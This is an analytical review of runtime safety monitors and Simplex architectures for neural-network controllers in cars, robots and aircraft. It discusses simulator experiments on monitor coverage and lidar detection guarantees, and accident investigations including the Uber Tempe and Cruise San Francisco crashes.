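Terrosi and colleagues used a closed loop to test whether a driving network can improve while its monitor becomes less effective. They saved one network at five stages of its training and ran each version through the same 2,400 trips in CARLA, a driving simulator. The trips started from 150 places in a simulated city, with four levels of traffic and four random variations of each level. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The monitor, which was the same for every version, compared two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object ahead, and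 signalled for emergency braking when the object came too close for that speed.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers replayed recorded trips and armed the brake only for the last two seconds. If the monitor had been switched on for the whole trip, an early false alarm could have slowed the car, which might then never have met the hazard that caused the original crash.

With twice the usual number of vehicles, the five versions performed as follows:

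| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.2784 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.2204 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.2133 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.2040 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network on its own became 26% safer, but the car with its monitor crashed 18% more often. The monitor averted 0.31 crashes per kilometre, down from 0.52, and failed to avert 0.20, up from 0.17. Further training had mostly removed hazards that the monitor could already handle, and had added a few that it couldn't. Popov and Strigini had predicted this effect from the mathematics of coverage.

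The same thing happened at every level of traffic:

| Traffic | Without the monitor, stage 2 | Without the monitor, stage 5 | With the monitor, stage 2 | With the monitor, stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.192 | 0.220 |

An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and reused it at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre on average. The simulated car had 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

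The drop in coverage is too large to be chance. Each figure comes from 600 trips, and if nearly all of them ended in a crash, as seems likely with such an unskilled driver, the sampling error in coverage is only about two percentage points. The rise in crashes with the monitor is less certain. In the heaviest case, the 18% rise is only about one and a half times its standard error by a rough calculation, although crashes rose at all four levels of traffic, which is more convincing. The comparison with stage 2 is also the most striking one, since at every level of traffic the monitored car crashed less often at stage 5 than at stages 1, 3 and 4.

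Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can happen. Their car crashed every two or three kilometres even at its best, far more often than would be acceptable on a real road, and they trained only one network, once. They suggest repeating the training many times, with better drivers, to find out how common the effect is. They conclude that, however common it is, a safety argument cannot assume that it is rare, so engineers have to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

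The experiment also overstates the monitor's benefit, because the replay method lets it prevent crashes but not cause them. The monitor raised a false alarm in between 0.4% and 1% of the simulation's safe time steps. At ten steps per second, a rate of 0.8% means an alarm every 12.5 seconds on average. The alarms probably came in bursts, but a real car that braked hard for each one would be unpleasant to ride in and dangerous to follow. The paper notes that such braking could make the effect worse if a better network learned bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that the monitor interrupted.

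### Training a network with its monitor switched on

Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alarms in training would reduce coverage further, but they do not test this. It plausibly would, because a network penalised only when the monitor raises an alarm learns to avoid the hazards that the monitor catches, while the hazards that the monitor misses remain.

The Neural Simplex experiments of Phan and colleagues come closest to a test. Their rover's network triggered far fewer overrides after they retrained it on commands that the monitor had rejected. But the monitor was proven to stop every unsafe command, so its coverage could not fall while the proof's assumptions held. We can therefore infer little from this result about a lidar check that misses a quarter of all crashes.

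A network can also come to depend on its supervisory layer. In the same group's pendulum experiment, penalising the network for its own unsafe commands prevented this. If the monitor is imperfect, however, the penalty may leave the remaining failures concentrated where the monitor is weakest. Developers who train this way would need to test each new version with the layer off, to check for dependence, and with it on, to remeasure coverage.

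### A lidar check with a guaranteed range

Terrosi and colleagues could measure how often their monitor failed, but could not know in advance which obstacles it would detect. In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) worked out in advance which obstacles a lidar check would detect. The check is part of a design they later renamed Perception Simplex. The primary controller in their tests was Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which uses neural networks for perception. A conventional lidar program with no learned parts runs alongside Apollo. If this program finds an obstacle that Apollo has not reported and that the car might hit, it applies the emergency brake.

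To avoid a collision, the car needs only the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that it must not cross, so the lidar program does not have to recognise anything. The program needs a strict limit on overestimates of the distance, because the car may brake too late if an obstacle seems farther away than it is. It can tolerate underestimates, which only make the car brake too early.

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each tilted at a fixed angle. The program treats the lowest beam's point as road and works upwards, computing the slope between each point and the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. Where it changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks the start of an obstacle.

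This makes it possible to calculate which obstacles the program must find. A beam that points down at an angle $\xi$ from a lidar at height $H_L$ is at height

$$H(D) = H_L - D\tan\xi$$

when it has travelled a horizontal distance $D$. If two beams hit a vertical obstacle, the slope between the two points is 90 degrees and the program cannot miss it. If only one beam hits it, the program detects the obstacle when

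$$\arctan\frac{H(D)}{D - g} > 10^\circ,$$

where $g$ is the distance at which the next beam down meets the road.

Suppose the lidar is 2 metres above the road, its beams are half a degree apart, and a box stands 50 metres away. The beam at 2.5 degrees below horizontal hits the road at 45.8 metres. At the box, the beam at 2 degrees is 25 cm above the ground and the beam at 1.5 degrees is 69 cm above it. If the box is 60 cm high, only one beam hits it. The slope from the last point on the road to the point on the box is then about 3.5 degrees, so the program misclassifies the box as a gentle rise. If the box is 70 cm high, two beams hit it and the program is certain to detect it. Bansal and colleagues extend the calculation to leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, sloping roads and small errors in the measured distance.

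#### From detection distance to a speed limit

The car must be able to stop within the distance $D$ at which detection is certain, less a small safety margin. Solving the usual stopping-distance formula for speed gives

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL,$$

where $a$ is the braking rate and $L$ the longest delay before braking. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, such as the back of a saloon car, a braking rate of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the researchers calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. Working backwards, this means the car can count on only about 21 metres for stopping, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. Most of that range is useless for the guarantee because the beams are too far apart by then.

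The assumed delay looks too short. In the researchers' own timing tests, the lidar program took up to 38 milliseconds and the check that follows it took up to 10. A total delay of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s. If the car also has to wait a tenth of a second for the next lidar scan, the limit falls to about 16.7 m/s. These corrections are small, but a worst-case guarantee has to include them.

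The guarantee also requires an obstacle to be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which for one of Waymo's lidars means 17 cm at a distance of 75 metres. The obstacle must stand beyond the point where the lowest beam meets the road, so detecting obstacles right next to the car requires extra sensors. The proof covers the separation of obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that group points and remove noise. The air must also be clear, because by the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated lidar's range would then be 10 metres in haze, for a speed limit of about 12 m/s. In dense fog it would be 1 metre, too short to reach the road, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

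The speed limit applies only to obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it is useful on a motorway with a central barrier but much less useful at a junction.

#### Tests of the guarantee

The researchers checked the lidar program on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes that Waymo had recorded on real roads. The labels marked 7,565 obstacles that the car might hit, counting an obstacle again in each new frame. The program met the criteria for distance and width in 7,402 cases. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye and attributed 153 to labels that were too large or out of place, and ten to a single vehicle that the program had split into two parts. They found no case in which the program had mistaken an obstacle for road. This is good evidence, although the program's designers decided which apparent misses to excuse.

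They then tested the whole loop in a simulator. The car started at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, and one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres, behind a stationary vehicle. They ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, or 2,400 runs in total. In the configuration of most interest, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list of detected objects, so only the lidar program could prevent a collision. In the second, for comparison, they applied full braking from the start, which is the best any monitor could do. In the third, Apollo drove by itself.

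At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the lidar check did exactly as well as immediate full braking, but above that speed it allowed more collisions. This result supports the theory, although only three of the eight speeds tested were below the limit. None was between 15 and 17.71 m/s, the top of the guaranteed range, where a mistake in the assumed delay would matter most.

The override also protects the car only when the networks fail to detect an obstacle, not when they detect it and the planner makes a bad decision. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the networks miss the deer, the safety layer brakes. As soon as they detect it, the safety layer releases the brake, even if the car then hits the deer. It does this because swerving might be worse than hitting the animal, and the lidar program cannot determine which is better.

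### Letting the safety layer use the network

The lidar program has no lane information and can only respond by braking to a stop, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked harmlessly in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these unnecessary stops by letting the network and the safety layer exchange information.

In one approach, when the planner's proposal breaks a limit, the safety layer reports which limit was broken and requests a new proposal. If the new proposal passes the check, the safety layer uses it. Otherwise, it brakes. This is safe for the same reason as ordinary Simplex switching.

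The other direction is more contentious, because the safety layer uses information from the network it is supposed to guard against, in this case the position of the lane markings. This information lets the safety layer brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignore the rest.

#### When this is allowed

Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread along it. They then ask which network functions the safety layer may use without weakening its protection against a missed obstacle:

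- It may use a function that has no path to or from the obstacle detector, such as lane detection.
- It may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as the software that prepares the camera images, because one fault there could disable both the detector and its monitor.
- They exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector's output, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

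The proof for lane detection is simple. If the network misses an obstacle but detects the lanes correctly, the safety layer receives correct information and stops the car as before, so the original guarantee, which covered only missed obstacles, still holds.

The price appears when both functions fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that wrong lane information makes the car's plan unsafe, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when no monitor is present, and $f_3$ the probability that wrong lane information also misleads the safety layer. If the lanes are wrong and the obstacle is missed, the probability of an unsafe plan is

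$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Perception Simplex:}\quad & f_1\\
\text{Synergistic Simplex:}\quad & f_1 + f_2 f_3(1-f_1)\\
\text{no monitor:}\quad & f_1 + f_2(1-f_1).
\end{aligned}
$$

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, these come to 0.20, 0.56 and 0.92. Using the lane information halves the monitor's benefit in this situation.

Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a car with wrong lane information is in danger anyway, much as it would be with broken brakes. They also state that the change introduces no new failure modes, which is hard to accept. If the network misses a stopped lorry ahead and also places the lane markings two metres too far to one side, Perception Simplex would brake for the lorry, but Synergistic Simplex might assign the lorry to the next lane and only stop accelerating.

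How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. The graph rules out a fault that spreads from one function to the other, but not a shared cause. In the experiment, a single driving network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so low sun or a dirty lens could corrupt both. This is the covariance problem again, and the paper's experiments cannot measure it because they assume the lane information is correct.

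#### What the exchange gained

The researchers tested the use of lane information in CARLA, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. They ran each arrangement ten times.

| Arrangement | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
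|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car in nine of ten runs with no danger. Adding lane information reduced this to three. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is uncertain because, with only ten runs, the true completion rate with lane information could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Completed trips took about 15 seconds under both safety layers, compared with 10.5 for the network alone, which drove faster than the guaranteed speed limit.

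With the obstacle in its own lane, the car completed no routes under either safety layer, because each run ended when it stopped. A request for a new plan should help here, but the driving network in CARLA could not accept outside constraints, so the researchers tested that part in nuPlan, another simulator, with a different planner. The car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs (74%), succeeding when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone in which the safety layer brakes. The researchers compare this result with the CARLA runs, but those used a different driver. Without nuPlan runs in which the planner received no constraints, it is unclear how much of the 74% comes from the exchange between the safety layer and the planner. No single system has yet used both directions at once.

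### A pendulum and a rover

On a physical machine, the monitor also has to work despite friction, imperfect measurements and a processor that is sometimes slow. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built Simplex systems for two machines at the Sant'Anna school in Pisa. Nesti (2026) describes the same experiments in the journal version.

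As in Biondi and colleagues' design, a hypervisor divided each machine's computer into two isolated compartments. The network ran under ordinary Linux in one, and the monitor and fallback ran in the other, which alone controlled the motors.

#### The pendulum

The pendulum stands upright at the end of a motor-driven arm and falls over within moments if nothing balances it. The network that balances it is tiny, with 769 parameters, and an ordinary linear controller serves as the fallback. From the angles of the arm and pendulum and their rates of change, $x$, the monitor computes an instability index,

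$$I = x^{\top} P x.$$

The matrix $P$ describes an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback can recover. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1. To provide hysteresis, it returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1.

In the demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum, and the network's response made it less stable. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum and then returned control to the network. The researchers report no failures but do not give the number of trials.

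Nesti and colleagues also left out a step that the Simplex proof requires. The monitor should predict the next state and switch before the pendulum leaves the safe region, but theirs checked only the current state. In principle, a single bad command could therefore push the pendulum too far for the fallback to recover. They acknowledge this and explain that they omitted the prediction because each cycle left little time for it and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region of recovery. To test the second reason, they varied their model's parameters by 5% and sampled states along the ellipsoid's edge, and the fallback recovered from all of them. The shortcut seems reasonable for this pendulum, but the safety claim depends on sampling and experience instead of a proof.

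The control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip from the safe compartment to the network took between 0.29 and 3.976 milliseconds, so the slowest command arrived only 24 microseconds before the deadline. The monitor needed only a few microseconds. If a command arrives late, the monitor detects this and uses the fallback, so a slow network reduces availability before it reduces safety. A larger network on the same computer would probably miss the deadline often.

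#### The rover

The rover had to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long and two metres wide, with two bends and a few obstacles. The safe compartment reduced each lidar scan to three distances, straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side, and passed them to the network, which set the speed and the rate of turn. The monitor used the same three distances to define three zones. In the outer zone it capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, in the middle zone at 1 m/s, and in the inner zone it stopped the rover until a person released it.

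The safe set had no formula here because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. The researchers adjusted the zones by experiment, then checked them by sending the rover towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s. It slowed in stages and stopped in time. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds, during which the rover would cover 30 cm at 3 m/s.

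In normal driving, the network never commands more than 1 m/s, so the two speed caps have no effect. To test them, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved along the corridor, entering the outer zone repeatedly and the middle zone briefly. The monitor slowed the rover each time, and it reached the end without an emergency stop.

The attack also exposes a weak point in the safety argument. The researchers had made the side zones smaller than a cautious design would require, because full-sized zones would have stopped the rover constantly in such a narrow corridor. They justified this by saying that the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s, but during the attack it could. The side zones therefore depended on a property of the network, the component they were meant to guard against. The rover hit nothing, but one successful run is weak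 evidence that it never would.

Nesti reports no missed obstacles and no false alarms in the rover experiments, but again does not give the number of runs. The network and monitor shared a lidar, so a lidar fault could have caused errors in both, and the experiments did not include such a fault.

The practical difficulties may be the most useful results. The safe compartment needed one of four processor cores on the pendulum's computer, but two on the rover's. Both compartments of the rover's computer needed network and USB ports, and the team had to redistribute these several times before everything worked. The rover's safe compartment also ran Linux and a standard robotics package, because the drivers for its sensors and motors required them. This put a great deal of unverified software in the compartment that should be easiest to verify. The robotics package sometimes behaved unexpectedly,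 which the researchers attributed to its complicated code.

### Steering an aircraft on the ground

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, worked on aircraft taxiing in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a network that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The steering software uses this estimate, so a large error may cause the aircraft to leave the pavement.

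Three monitors estimate the same distance by other means. One adds up the velocities reported by satellite positioning, one finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and one adds up the accelerations measured by inertial sensors. A selector continually picks the estimate with the least uncertainty. It normally uses satellite positioning, switches to image processing if that becomes more accurate, and uses the inertial estimate only when the other two are unavailable.

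This order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. After 30 seconds, an error of 0.05 m/s in the satellite velocity puts the estimated position off by 1.5 metres. An error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts it off by 4.5 metres, and this error grows with the square of the time. The system therefore uses the painted line to correct the satellite estimate, and starts the inertial estimate from the best value available. These corrections are necessary, but they mean the monitors are not independent. If the image processing mistakes a tar seam for the centreline, the other two estimates can also be wrong. Glare could affect both the image processing and the network, because both use camera images.

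The system can command normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This helps the system meet a design requirement to avoid unnecessary stops, which would leave the aircraft in the way of others on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. The system uses it only to help decide when normal taxiing can resume after an intervention.

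To provoke failures, the team trained one version of the network only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft before it violated the safety limits. Changing the time of day is a better test than inserting artificial errors, because the network makes its own mistakes in the kind of conditions that would cause them in service. Cofer does not report the number of runs, needless stops or failures, so the demonstrations show that the arrangement can work but do not estimate its coverage.

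The team used formal specifications to generate the code for the selector and for the component that issues the speed commands, with a proof that the code satisfies the specifications. The proof does not cover the accuracy of the three estimates. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because the aircraft moves slowly, can stop, and has a painted line to follow. The programme's next problem was avoiding other aircraft in flight, where the fallback has to choose a new route and the monitor has to rely on assumptions about what the other pilot will do.

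## Systems in use and accident investigations

Evidence from systems in use consists of individual events, because outside the laboratory no one chooses the hazard or repeats the run. The best-documented successes of a supervisory layer come from a fighter aircraft, and two of the best-documented failures come from self-driving cars.

### A fighter aircraft that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The pilot is the primary controller, a computer is the monitor, and the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces the system to nearly three decades of research by the company, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16s in September 2014, according to Air Force Magazine.

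The computer keeps checking its projected recovery against a terrain map, and the pilot stays in control as long as that path clears the ground by a margin. The right moment to intervene therefore depends on the dive. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive follows roughly an arc of a circle and loses a height of

$$h = \frac{v^2}{a}\,(1 - \cos\gamma),$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\gamma$ the dive angle and $a$ the acceleration that bends its path upwards. At 250 m/s, with an $a$ of 40 m/s², the pull-out costs about 780 metres from a 60-degree dive and 210 metres from a 30-degree dive. If rolling upright takes a second, the aircraft loses another 217 or 125 metres first. The computer has to act about 1,000 metres above the ground in the steep dive, but can wait until about 330 metres in the shallow one. An alarm at a fixed height of 1,000 metres would interrupt ordinary low flying all the time.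 Air Combat Command lists it as a design rule that the system should activate only when a ground collision requires it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warning and two radio calls from the instructor had no effect, so a system that only warned the pilot would have failed. As the instructor called a third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been losing at least 900 feet per second on average, a rate at which it would fall 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

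AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Most of these pilots would presumably have died without the system, though this cannot be verified. In two other cases, reported by Popular Science, the pilots were unconscious when the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both woke during the pull-up and helped to finish it. With so few seconds left, they seem unlikely to have woken in time without the system.

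AFRL also says that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16's controlled flights into terrain, which account for 75% of F-16 deaths. AFRL helped develop the system, so this estimate is not independent, and there have been too few saves to confirm it. Even if Auto GCAS had faced 11 fatal dives and stopped them all, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it prevents at least 76% of such crashes. The count of saves also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups.

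Auto GCAS protects against collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft, for which the developers built a separate system. Its protection is also limited by the quality of its terrain map and navigation data. Service use revealed problems that years of testing had missed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2016, two years after the first installations, a test squadron was still trying out fixes for issues found in the field.

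This record supports the architecture but provides little evidence about its use with neural networks, because the primary controller is a person. The check works the same way whether a person or a network is flying, but pilots rarely fly at the edge of what the fallback can recover from. A network trained to save time or fuel might do so constantly, and would then depend far more on the safety margins. The monitoring task is also unusually easy because the terrain is fixed and already mapped, whereas a car's monitor has to find obstacles that nobody has mapped.

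### Tempe: a delay against false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's data.

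Uber's software, the primary controller, had its own emergency braking logic. Volvo had fitted the car with a separate automatic braking system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. Any of these could have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

| Seconds before impact | The software's classification of the pedestrian | The software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detects her, predicts no conflict |
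| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between unknown object and vehicle | Assumes she is standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The same |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the car needed about 28 metres to stop at a braking rate of 7 m/s². But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

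The software then suppressed braking for another second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the danger persisted afterwards, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

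The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered as well as the delay. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, full braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. With the build-up limit still in place, removing the delay alone would have reduced it only to about 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, and allowed full permitted braking to soften a collision as well as to prevent one. With those changes, the same calculation gives about 23 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms afterwards, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

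Volvo's braking system, an independent monitor, switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the impact speed. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing the frequency of its own radars and agreeing with Volvo on which system had priority, and it left Volvo's braking on.

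The operator was the only remaining safeguard. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and oversight. The company had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, which was evidence that operator inattention was a predictable failure.

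The crash is strong evidence of how layers of protection can depend on one another. Uber's software could wait because the operator was supposed to act, while the operator had little to do because the software usually drove well. The car nominally had several protections, but none was ready to brake hard in the last seconds before impact. The crash is weak evidence against independent monitors, because the only independent automatic monitor was off. It also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, although Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

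A simple distance rule would have helped less than one might expect from the 107 metres. The pedestrian was only partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. Immediate full braking would only just have stopped the car in time, and with a half-second delay before the brakes acted, it would still have hit her at about 25 mph. To brake earlier, a monitor would have had to predict that she would keep walking, and making that kind of judgement complicates a monitor.

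### San Francisco: a fallback that caused harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two documents' timelines and drew the safety lessons that both had left out of their scope.

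Cruise's self-driving software was the primary controller and used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move. A collision detection system responded to impacts with one of two fallbacks, an emergency stop or a less drastic move to the outermost lane. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop. Koopman points out that the risk in this state need not be minimal.

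The monitor detected the collision but located it incorrectly. Just before impact, the pedestrian lay so low and so close to the car that the lidar sensors the monitor used could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The prescribed response to a side impact was to pull over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

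A mapping error then contributed to the accident. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software searched for another place to stop. The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph.

The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel turned differently from the others. Another monitor, which checks for malfunctions, detected the mismatch 5.8 seconds after the impact and stopped the car three seconds later. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The monitor was slow, had no information about pedestrians and was not designed for such a case, but it worked because it relied on wheel speeds instead of the faulty estimate of her position. One of the car's side cameras showed her legs throughout,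 but the software never identified them.

Koopman and Exponent emphasise different things about the initial impact. Exponent judged that a human driver would probably not have avoided it, and that the taxi might not have either. But it also calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely by commanding the brakes as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The taxi commanded them 0.25 seconds before impact. Koopman argues that a computer with fast reactions should have done better, and adds that the taxi had tracked her walking into the next lane, where the other car hit her, without treating the situation as dangerous. Exponent and Koopman agree that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

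Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) locates the defect in the collision detection subsystem and covers 950 units of the driverless software. Cruise said that with its software update the car would have remained stationary. The update corrects this specific error, but a fallback is still safe only from certain starting states, as in the Simplex proofs. Pulling over may be safe for a car with a failed sensor but dangerous for one with a person underneath it, and a monitor that confuses these situations will choose the wrong manoeuvre, even if the car performs it correctly.

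Staying stopped after every collision can also cause problems. Cruise's stopped cars had already caused friction with the city by blocking traffic and emergency services. But a stopped car can usually wait for a slower decision-maker. Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have needed at least a remote operator's approval before moving again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A rule that kept the car stationary until they answered would probably have prevented the dragging, with only a short delay.

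As in Tempe, investigators found no broken component. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident, so checks for malfunctions before the trip could not have revealed the problem. The case is good evidence that a fallback can add harm. It does not show how often pulling over makes matters worse, because nobody has published how many times it helped.

### Networks behind explicit limits

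Neural networks also control some slower equipment within written limits. In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described using them to control data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the networks predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the system selects the settings that use the least energy while satisfying the operators' safety constraints. It discards low-confidence options. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them, and operators can return to conventional rules at any time.

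This is close to the textbook arrangement, and the setting is favourable because temperatures change over minutes and the conventional rules can keep the building cool by themselves. The companies that made the system reported energy savings of around 30% after several months, but that figure measures efficiency, not how well the supervisory layer works. Judging that layer would require knowing how many settings the local system rejected and whether they were really unsafe.

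Kovatchev and colleagues (2024), in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, trained a neural network to imitate a conventional insulin controller. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used both controllers in random order, for 20 hours each. Their blood sugar was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, and there were no serious adverse events. The trial shows that a network can closely reproduce a controller that already works. It did not test a controller with and without a supervisory layer, so it cannot show what any limits on the dose contributed. The network was also used for only 300 hours in total, and the absence of serious events in that time is compatible with a true rate of one per hundred hours.

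Nvidia said in January 2026 that its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a neural network for the core driving task and runs a conventional system in parallel to provide safety limits. Because the driver still has to supervise the car, even an excellent accident record would not show how much the conventional system contributed to safety.

### What gets counted

There is a public count of Auto GCAS's saves but not of its failures, so outsiders cannot calculate its coverage. If it had missed one fatal dive besides its 11 saves, its coverage would be 92%, and if it had missed five, 69%. Investigations of self-driving cars have the opposite gap, because they describe failures in great detail but leave out the occasions when a monitor worked and there was no crash to investigate. Differences between the fighter's record and the two car crashes would therefore reflect what gets published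 more than which supervisory layer is better.

Investigators also select cases by the harm done, not by the type of error. If the Cruise taxi had misjudged a collision with a traffic cone and pulled over, probably no one outside the company would have noticed the same defect. False alarms are even harder to find. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. Needless braking could cause such crashes, but the tally does not show how often it did.

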